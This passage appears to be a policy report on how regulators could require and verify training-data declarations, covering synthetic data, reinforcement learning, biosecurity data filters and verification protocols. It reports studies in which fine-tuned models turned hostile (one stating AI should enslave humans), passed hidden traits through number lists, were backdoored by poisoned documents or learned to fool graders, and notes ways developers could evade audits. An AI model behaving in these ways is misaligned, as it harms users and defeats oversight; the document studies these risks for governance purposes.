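The list would also be a fair guide to what the model has learned. When the researchers asked their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, about subjects from the source articles, it declined to answer 20% of the time. For subjects outside them, it declined 67% of the time, and the accuracy of the facts it stated fell from 82% to 62%. A comparable model trained on web text declined 7% of the questions about the same outside subjects and was 81% accurate. The list is a fair guide for SYNTH because its developers tied each factual answer to a source passage. A generator without that constraint could add knowledge from its own training, and the source list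 wouldn't show it.

Synthetic data also moves computing out of the training run. By the compute formula, Baguettotron-600M took about

C ≈ 6 × (5.94 × 10⁸) × (1.58 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generating model. A model with 12 billion parameters, the size of the one that wrote SYNTH's questions, would have needed about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to write all 80 billion tokens, more than three times as much as the training took. Pleias' *SYNTH* reports a similar imbalance for two smaller models, whose final training runs took less than 1,000 hours on H100 chips, while the whole project, including data generation, took 20,000.

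All of this is below the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, but a large developer could do the same on a larger scale. If a compute ceiling covered only the training run, the developer could use a lot of compute to generate better data beforehand and still report a small run. The declaration should therefore include the compute used to generate the data.

### Small datasets with large effects

A thousand examples can be enough to change how a model reasons. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 difficult, varied and well-written questions from about 59,000. They added reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on the AIME test rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they forced it to reason for longer. A random 1,000 questions worked much less well, and all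 59,000 worked about as well as the chosen 1,000.

If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the set would have had 5 million. Qwen2.5's developers pretrained the family on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the set would be about 0.00003% of the total. *LIMO*, also from 2025, reported a similar AIME score with 817 examples. Both teams started from Qwen2.5 models, which had already learned a lot of mathematics. The examples probably taught the model to use knowledge it already had, so the same 1,000 examples might do little for a weaker model.

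Small datasets can also add new skills. Baguettotron-600M could not at first call outside tools such as a search engine or calculator. After training on about 1.5 billion more tokens, less than 1% of its training total and most of them examples of tool use, it scored 53.1% on a standard test of tool use. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, in a test on an earlier Nemotron model, adding synthetic legal data raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7.

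Small datasets can have effects a developer doesn't want. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. All the examples were about programming, but on a set of selected questions about other subjects, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

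The team also trained a model on the same flawed code, except that the user requested it for a security class. That model did not become generally hostile. A declaration listing "6,000 programming examples" would be equally true of both datasets, as would a count of their security flaws.

Later work found the same effect with data other than code and in small models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time, with the effect appearing in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the change. This helps developers who notice the problem, but it also means that a few hundred examples at the end of a run can matter more than billions at the start.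 A few hundred deliberately poisoned documents can also plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

An authority therefore shouldn't let developers leave out datasets below a minimum share, as the EU template does for public datasets. For post-training, developers could list every dataset and attach the small ones in full. Inspectors could read 6,000 short examples in a few weeks.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

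Reading the examples would not always show what a model will learn from them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

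The team also repeated the experiment with a model that had become hostile through training on insecure code, and removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its lists. The copy trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

The transfer generally worked only if both models had started from the same parameters. Otherwise, the student usually learned the numbers without the teacher's habits. The researchers proved, for a simplified case, that if a student and its teacher start out identical, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The student can therefore pick up some of the teacher's other habits.

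*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. It also found the effect fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. It is unclear how often such transfer happens in ordinary training, where developers mix data from many models.

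Developers do see more obvious traits carry over into synthetic data. NVIDIA found that some of the models it used to generate data occasionally wrote reasoning that sided with a particular political entity or promoted nationalist views, so it deleted examples with phrases such as "our nation". A keyword filter like this could not catch a preference hidden in numbers.

This is a strong reason to require developers to declare the exact version of each generating model and whether it shares its starting parameters with the new model. If it does, officials should also test the generating model for unwanted behaviour. This matters most for developers such as OpenAI that generate data with their own earlier models.

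### Why reinforcement learning doesn't fit in a table of tokens

A developer could count the tokens generated in a reinforcement learning run once it ends, but the count would be a poor measure of the training. Pretraining corrects the model on every token, whereas an attempt of several thousand tokens in reinforcement learning may get a single score. A billion tokens of attempts and a billion tokens of web text therefore aren't comparable amounts of training.

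The grader also affects what the model learns. Two developers could use the same 20,000 programs as tasks and report identical token tables, even if one rewards its model for fixing flaws in the programs and the other rewards its model for exploiting those flaws to break in.

The usual compute formula, 6 × N × D, is also inaccurate when a model trains on its own attempts. Generating each attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training on it takes about 6, so the total is 8 × N × D if the developer uses every attempt. An official who divided the compute by 6N would overestimate the number of tokens by a third, and by more if the developer discarded many attempts or used a large model as the grader.

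Nemotron 3 Nano shows that developers can describe this stage in other units. Its report lists 121,000 competition mathematics problems, 22,000 programming problems and 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mainly in science and technology. For the programming problems, the graders are sets of up to 50 automatic tests. For chat, the grader is another model with 235 billion parameters. An authority could require four fields along these lines:

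| Field | What the developer would declare | What officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number, subject, source and a random sample | Whether the subjects fit the purpose of the exemption |
| Environments | The software, tools and networks the model can use | Whether it could reach real systems |
| Graders | Test programs, human instructions, or the name and version of a grading model | What earns a high score, and whether the model could cheat |
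| Compute | FLOP for writing attempts, grading and training, and the number of attempts per task | How large this stage is compared with pretraining |

The task field needs a sample because task labels can also mislead. "Science questions" could mean school physics or the steps for growing a virus. Random samples would work better here than for a web corpus because there are far fewer tasks and each one is short.

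Developers should also report the share of attempts that succeed, by subject, at the start and end of the run. Training software usually records this. If the success rate on tasks about finding software flaws rises from 5% to 60%, officials have a measurement of that capability and don't need to infer it from the data. Officials should confirm the figure on secret tasks, in case the model has learned to fool the grader. The application could include the starting rate, since the developer can measure it before the run by having the existing model try the tasks.

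## Hazardous-content filtering: the field most closely tied to capability

Since 2025, several teams have measured the effect of hazardous-content filters by training two models that differ only in the filter and giving both the same tests. The filtered models did worse on the subject the filter targeted and about as well on most others. No other field in a data declaration has comparable evidence linking it to a dangerous capability, although the tests measure related knowledge and not the ability to build a weapon.

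### A two-step filter for dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of such a filter. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted to keep a language model ignorant of biology that could help someone create a biological threat. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used facts about virology and laboratory techniques that are related to such threats but not dangerous in themselves.

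The training data consisted of 410 million web documents, about 500 billion tokens, followed by a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and worked questions. The filter has two steps:

1. Software searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of 15,231 papers on the target topics. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data.
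2. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

The first step is a simple text search that needs no AI chips and clears more than 90% of the documents. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, so a developer could hardly refuse because of the computing required.

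The team tried several versions:

| Version | Web documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone, throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Word list alone for web text, both steps for midtraining (threshold 0.0105) | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Both steps throughout, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

When only the threshold changed, the filter removed 2.02% of midtraining documents instead of 4.96%. A declaration that named the classifier but not its threshold would not show this difference.

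In the second version, the team replaced the documents it removed from midtraining with biology documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science about the same. A filtered run's domain mix can therefore look just like an unfiltered run's.

In tests, the word list caught 98% of the documents on the target topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics. The second figure would be lower on ordinary web text, because about 36% of the test documents were on target, a far higher share than on the web. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed only about a ninth of the web documents that the word list had flagged. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight out of nine flagged web documents were harmless. A declared error rate is therefore of little use unless the developer also describes the documents used to measure it.

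### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team repeated a little text when training the filtered models to reach the same total. One run took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval under MIRI's draft treaty. This is more than the 2.3 × 10²² FLOP given by the compute formula, because the team's software repeated some calculations to save memory.

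| Test | Unfiltered | Word list throughout | Word list, then both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology, choosing from four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target biology, without seeing the four answers together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on either biology test. In the second test, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance, or barely better.

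An authority that used the original multiple-choice test would measure skill at taking tests as well as knowledge of biology. A model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46% on it, and three other models correctly answered 32% of the questions from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions before calculating the first row of the table.

Filtering also held up better against further training than safeguards added after training did. It withstood up to 10,000 steps on related text, about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as long as the other safeguards lasted. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the filtered knowledge. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on, and the researchers acknowledge that a determined group could train on more. They think good data would be harder to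 obtain than computing power.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute even this result. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they retested two of the models and argue that removing data doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. If the developer plans to let people download the model, an authority should treat a filter as a delay of uncertain length.

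The filter also didn't stop models from answering questions well when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. An exempted model with a search engine could therefore look up much of what the developer had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could find the passage too, so the model might add little. It might add more if it can combine dozens of papers that the person could not understand.

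The team also tried adding deliberately false biology text to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and on some tests it raised the filtered models' scores. An applicant should get credit for adding false text only if it can show that the text worked.

### Anthropic's filter and the trouble with test scores

In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared six kinds of classifier by F1 score, which combines the share of target documents caught with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

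The best classifier was a large model that followed written instructions, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. The researchers expected better filtering when the large model checked what the small one flagged, but a model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the weapons test than one trained on unfiltered data. This was probably because the documents used to test the classifiers were written by AI and didn't resemble real web pages closely enough. An official who compared two applicants by their F1 scores could also wrongly assume that the higher score meant the better filter.

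With the small classifier alone, the score on the weapons test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless subjects. To judge the size of the effect, the researchers subtracted the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Anthropic's filtered model lost about one third of the score above chance. By the same calculation, the second filtered version in *Deep Ignorance* lost 50% when the model chose from four answers and 84% when it was not shown the answers together. The tests covered different subjects, and Anthropic's unfiltered model had little of the relevant knowledge to begin with, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's filter was worse.

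Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.939, while *Deep Ignorance* used 0.0105. Each classifier has its own scale, so officials can't tell from these numbers which filter was more lenient. The share of documents removed would be more useful, but Chen and colleagues do not give it.

### Removing passages instead of documents

A news report may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a developer that deletes the whole report loses the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses a classifier to mark individual tokens. The training software then either ignores the marked tokens when it adjusts the model or replaces them with a placeholder.

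The models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to have dangerous skills, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, deleting tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, while removing whole documents produced one of about 30 times.

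At 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest model would take about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1/7,000 of that is about 5.6 × 10¹⁶. Training the smallest model in the study would take about eight times the latter amount, so the 7,000 figure presumably relies on some extrapolation. The advantage over document filtering is still very large, and both methods worked better on larger models.

On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, the subject closest to the filter's target, and did not noticeably lower them in other subjects.

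Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of classifier mistakes by switching some labels at random. Even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, and sufficiently large models can then relearn most of the harmless material from what remains. But removing more text made the models worse in every area.

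Models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, while still answering ordinary ones. This is evidence against the objection that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject to recognise questions it should refuse. However, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer should therefore state which method it used, and whether the "share removed" is a share of tokens or documents.

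Another technique leaves the dangerous text in the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how developers can steer what a model learns about a subject into a set of parameters reserved for it, then remove that knowledge. In a test on Wikipedia articles, this removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than two ordinary filters caused, and it worked better when articles were mislabelled. A developer using the technique could truthfully declare that it had filtered nothing, even though the released model lacked the knowledge. Officials would need to know about the technique for this reason, and because a complete model, with the dangerous knowledge, would exist until the developer removed the parameters.

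### Viral data in biology models

Some AI models learn from DNA or proteins instead of text. Their training data is easier to filter because biological databases usually record which species a sequence came from. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

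After the filtering, the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. When users asked it to generate sequences for such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. *The time window before biological AI spreads* concludes that a dataset's composition shapes capability, and warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate models trained on secret data. But nobody trained a version of Evo 2 on data that included the viruses, so the size of the filter's effect is unknown.

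*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, but their loss on other proteins hardly changed.

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, both groups improved by about 0.23. Each combination of model and filter had only one training run, so the exact figures could be partly luck, but the pattern matches Rathi and Radford's results for text.

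The experiment also shows that the share of data removed is a poor measure of a filter's strength. For the 650-million-parameter model, a narrow filter removed proteins from human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the data. A broad filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data. The broad filter removed 42 times as much data but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

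Later training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at modest cost, although larger models cost more to retrain. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly found that a genome model could regain its abilities after a viral species was left out of its training data. For models that anyone can download, Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or the data.

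### Grading biological data by risk

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). They depend on what a model could learn from the data:

| Level | Data covered, in outline | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of use |
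| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Only for users with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural strains, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would bring their software to a secure facility and take away only results that staff had checked. A model trained there on the most hazardous data might have to stay there. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

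*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) addresses the subject in *Science*. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on some biological data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that most of it would stay open. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that controls could slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, which helps only if officials recognise the outbreak quickly.

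The levels would suit a data declaration well. A developer of self-driving cars could state that its corpus contains nothing above BDL-0, and a vaccine developer could explain why it needs BDL-3. Such statements would be much more informative than "5% science". But the proposal covers only newly created data, and anyone can already download many viral sequences. It also has no levels for text, such as papers that describe laboratory methods, so a declaration for a language model would need a similar scale for text.

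The scale also assumes that a model needs data on dangerous traits to predict them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses spread or survive. Maiwald and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because removing some viral families had little effect on predictions for the others, and the models did not simply work out the missing families from their relatives.

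### Skills, and knowledge a model can work out

These filters target facts that appear in a small part of the corpus. General skills are harder to remove. A model that has learned from ordinary code to find and repair flaws in programs has most of what it needs to exploit them. A developer could delete hacking tutorials, but removing the underlying skill would probably require deleting so much code that the model became a bad programmer.

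Filters also seem to work poorly against bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful behaviour, and some prompts misled it more easily. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

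A capable model may also reconstruct what the developer removed. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford warn that very large models might similarly learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Greater size has not helped models overcome the filters in tests on text models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and no experiment yet shows whether the trend reverses at their scale.

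### What a useful entry would contain

Developers currently disclose very little about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier developers who mentioned it gave no precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but does not say how much data was removed or give error rates. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future. An official could not tell from this report, or from OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, whether the model's training data contained papers on dangerous viruses.

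For an imaginary medical model with a corpus of 500 million documents, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Topics targeted | Making pathogens more harmful, and producing biological weapons |
| Method | Word list, then a named classifier with a threshold of 0.02 |
| Misses | 7% of 1,000 target documents that the developer had not used to build the filter |
| False alarms | About 1.8% of harmless medical and biology documents |
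| Share removed | 2 million documents, or 0.4% |
| Stages covered | Pretraining, midtraining and post-training examples, but not text the model writes during reinforcement learning |
| Reference test, dangerous biology | 41% without the filter, 28% with it (guessing gives 25%) |
| Reference test, medicine | 62% without the filter, 61% with it |

Officials can use these figures to estimate how much dangerous material remains. Suppose inspectors read a random 2,000 of the removed documents and find that 186 really are on the target topics. The filter then caught about 186,000 target documents (9.3% of the 2 million removed). Since it catches 93% of target documents, the corpus originally contained about 186,000 / 0.93 = 200,000, of which the filter missed about 14,000.

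The estimate is rough because it rests on only 1,000 test documents. The true miss rate could easily be between 5.4% and 8.6%, which would mean 11,000 to 18,000 missed documents. The estimate could be off by much more if the test documents were unlike those in the corpus, as Anthropic's test documents were.

The developer could have used the word list alone. If the list flagged 8% of the corpus and missed 2% of the target documents, only 4,000 target documents would remain, but the developer would lose 40 million documents overall. If the corpus contained 100 million documents on medicine and biology, and nearly everything flagged was among them, the model would lose about 40% of the text on its subject. With the classifier, it loses less than 2%. The right threshold therefore depends on the purpose of the exemption, since the stricter filter would suit a model for a self-driving car, which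 doesn't need virology, but not this one.

A count of 14,000 or 4,000 documents doesn't translate directly into a capability, so the entry needs a reference test. In the example, the score above chance fell from 16 points to 3, a loss of about 81%, while the medical score fell by one point. This is good evidence that the filter worked, at least at the size tested.

The developer should not train an unfiltered version of the full model for comparison, because that would create the model the filter is meant to prevent. Training a smaller pair of models, one filtered and one unfiltered, is safer. If they are too small, though, even the unfiltered one will score no better than chance on the dangerous-biology test, and the comparison will not show the filter's effect. A pair the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance* would be large enough, but each model would need approval under MIRI's draft.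 The authority could ask for pairs of two or three sizes to see whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered scores grows with model size, and also test the finished model.

Officials should examine the list of stages as closely as the error rates. A developer could filter the web text perfectly and then add a small set of virology exercises in midtraining, or have an unfiltered model write new ones. Officials should also ask whether the finished model will have access to a search engine, since filtering the training data doesn't affect what the model retrieves later.

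### What the public should see

Most of this entry should go only to the regulator. The word list and threshold would help someone write a dangerous document that passes the filter, and the removed documents would give them a collection of the material the developer was trying to keep out of reach. O'Brien and colleagues kept their removed documents private even though the target knowledge was only a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. EleutherAI's blog post on the work, *Deep Ignorance*, explains that the researchers could be relatively open about the rest because the target knowledge was harmless. A developer filtering for real weapons knowledge could not be as open.

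The public could still learn that the developer filtered out material on biological weapons, which stages the filter covered, roughly how much it removed and whether the reference test showed a clear effect. These details wouldn't help an attacker much, and they would let outsiders notice a developer that had no filter.

The regulator doesn't need its own copy of the removed documents either. Inspectors can read a sample at the developer's site, as in the example, and take away only the counts. Keeping the documents on site matters most if the inspectors come from rival states, because a government that wanted a weapons programme would find the removed documents more useful than the training recipe.

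## What can be checked: tokenizers, training records and attestations

A developer could show inspectors a clean corpus and train on a different one, so officials have to check both that the data matches its description and that the training run used it. If inspectors can open the files, they can check the description by sampling the data, as in China's rules. Researchers have developed several methods for checking that a run used the data, and one for estimating a data mix without seeing any of it.

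### Estimating the mix from a tokenizer

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. Software starts with single bytes, which are roughly single characters, and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a sample of text. It merges the most common pair into a new token, then counts again and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. This produces an ordered list of merges, which many companies publish even when the model is closed, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

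Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed how to work back from the order of the merges to the proportions of the text. Suppose a sample contains only English and code, and three pairs occur this often per 1,000 characters (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | In English | In code | In a mix with code share *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 8 | 30 − 22a |
| i + n | 20 | 10 | 20 − 10a |
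| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20 | 20a |

If t + h is the first merge, it was at least as common as the semicolon pair, so 30 − 22a ≥ 20a and *a*, the share of code in the sample, is at most 0.71. If the semicolon pair comes next, it was at least as common as i + n, so 20a ≥ 20 − 10a and *a* is at least 0.67. These two merges are enough to place that share between 67% and 71%.

A real list has tens of thousands of merges, and each merged pair was more common than every other pair available at that point. The analyst counts pairs in example texts from each category and looks for the category shares that satisfy all these inequalities. The examples never match the developer's text exactly, so some inequalities will conflict. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the shares that violate them least.

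Hayase and colleagues measured their method's accuracy on tokenizers they built from 10-gigabyte mixes they had chosen themselves. With five categories, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for natural languages, 0.06 for programming languages, and 1.3 for domains such as books, web pages and academic papers. Random guessing was off by about 20 points. Domains are harder to separate because English books and English web pages share most of their vocabulary.

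The method also depends on having sample text similar to the tokenizer's training text. When the researchers built tokenizers from web text in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

### Commercial tokenizers, and why the estimates can mislead

These are some of the estimates for tokenizers that companies had released:

| Tokenizer | Estimated content |
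|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% languages other than English |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% languages other than English |
| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% languages other than English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code, 38.8% English |

The GPT-2 figure fits what OpenAI had disclosed, since it had filtered that model's data to keep only English.

The main limit is that a developer can build the tokenizer from different data than it uses to train the model. Meta reported that its first Llama model's training data was 82% web text and 4.5% books. An estimate from the tokenizer gave 11.3% web text and 23.1% books, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built it from a separate mix. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same tokenizer as trained on Llama's pretraining data. Both accounts could be right if Meta built the tokenizer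 from a sample of the pretraining data that had different proportions of each source. An official who compared the tokenizer with an honest declaration could therefore wrongly conclude that the developer had lied.

Companies also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI used GPT-3.5's tokenizer for GPT-4, and Meta made Llama 3's by adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in GPT-3.5's list. A reused tokenizer is no evidence about the new model's corpus. A developer that wanted to mislead officials could also build a tokenizer from a harmless mix of data at very little cost.

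Developers can make the analysis harder by withholding the merge list, which a tokenizer can work without, according to *Train It and Forget It* (2025). However, Zhang, Ren and colleagues estimated the data mix from the vocabulary alone in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026). This is possible because developers usually number tokens in the order of merging. When they tested the method on SmolLM, whose real mix is public, the average error was about 6% of each category's true share, compared with 9% for Hayase and colleagues' method.

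About 11% of SmolLM's training mix was Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written textbooks and similar material. Zhang and colleagues estimated this share using Wikipedia and scientific papers as example text. The estimate was good, but it measured how much text had that style and vocabulary and could not show that an AI had written it.

For an exempted run, a tokenizer is most useful as an easy first check on languages and code. If a developer declared 5% code and analysis of the tokenizer indicated 60%, officials would have good reason to ask why. The method can't detect a few hundred virology papers, because they are too rare to change the order of the merges. Testing the model itself for particular documents doesn't work well either. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many such tests did little better than guessing when developers had removed duplicates from the pretraining data.

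### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a developer to prove which data produced a model:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the data changes. The hash determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data.
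2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, a verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, and tests whether each checkpoint could have come from the one before it and the data declared for that segment.

Without the first step, a dishonest developer could start from the finished model and work backwards, for example by inventing starting parameters close to the final ones. Changing a single document would change the hash and reshuffle all the data, so the checkpoints would no longer match the data order.

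The tests that need the least computing use the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. The verifier takes 1% of the text in each segment and checks whether the model improved more on it than on unseen text. This exposes made-up checkpoints and data that the developer declared but left out of training. The tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. For a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, that would be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about nine days on 16 H100 chips.

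These tests can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. To find it, the verifier has to re-run a segment of training and check whether the result matches the developer's next checkpoint. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% code to one segment of a test run, re-running that segment exposed the change. The run had 18 segments, so re-running one took nearly 6% of the whole run's computing, more than four times as much as the other tests took. Verifiers would therefore re-run only a few segments, chosen at random or because the parameters had changed by a suspicious amount.

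The tests could still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and Choi and colleagues don't claim they are provably secure. The largest model they trained had only 124 million parameters, although they saw the same memory effect in public models of up to 1 billion. The verifier also needs chips that can reproduce parts of the run and access to the developer's most sensitive files.

The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes this limitation and also calls for research on proving that a model was not trained on a given dataset, which is the kind of claim a developer makes when it declares a hazardous-content filter.

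### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking into the training run. Each time the training software updates the model, a second program records fingerprints of the data used and of the parameters before and after the update. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change the record later without breaking the chain. It also replays a random 1% of the updates to confirm that the declared data gives the recorded result. The verifier then only has to check the record.

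This made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory on a model with 2.02 billion parameters. The timings covered about 100 million tokens, but a full run for a model that size would normally use at least 40 billion.

The system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time when the amounts were large enough for a known poisoning attack. But the researchers spread the changes evenly over the run. If a developer confined undeclared data to ten updates, replaying 1% of updates would have a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of missing all ten. Choi and colleagues used about 490,000 tokens per update, so ten updates would hold 4.9 million tokens, roughly the size of the 1,000 worked examples in *s1* that nearly doubled a model's score in competition mathematics. An authority could demand more replays for the stages where small datasets matter most. Replaying 30%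 of updates would cut the chance of missing all ten to about 3%, and replaying everything might be feasible for a short post-training stage.

A verifier with access to the training data can also use the record to check whether the data included a particular passage. Officials could look for their own secret test questions or for known dangerous papers. The check compares fingerprints of exact text, so it would presumably miss a reworded copy.

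The main weakness is that the recording program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge or alter its behaviour. This assumption may be reasonable for academic research, but a government trying to evade a treaty would have far more resources to attack the program.

### Attestations that keep the data secret

Developers might accept checks more readily if officials could confirm a fact about the data without seeing it. One way to do this is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation gave the stated result without disclosing the inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then request further calculations on the same data. For example,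 an official could ask what share of the tokens a given classifier labels as virology and get a proven answer. The method would suit an agreement whose inspectors come from rival states.

However, proving every step of training is very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as too resource-intensive and difficult for routine training of large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains a less demanding approach, which is to prove one property of the training or the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues generated such proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters in 131 seconds, counting only the operations their benchmark covered. Officials could use such a proof to confirm a model's loss on text they had chosen, but it contains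 no information about what the model was trained on.

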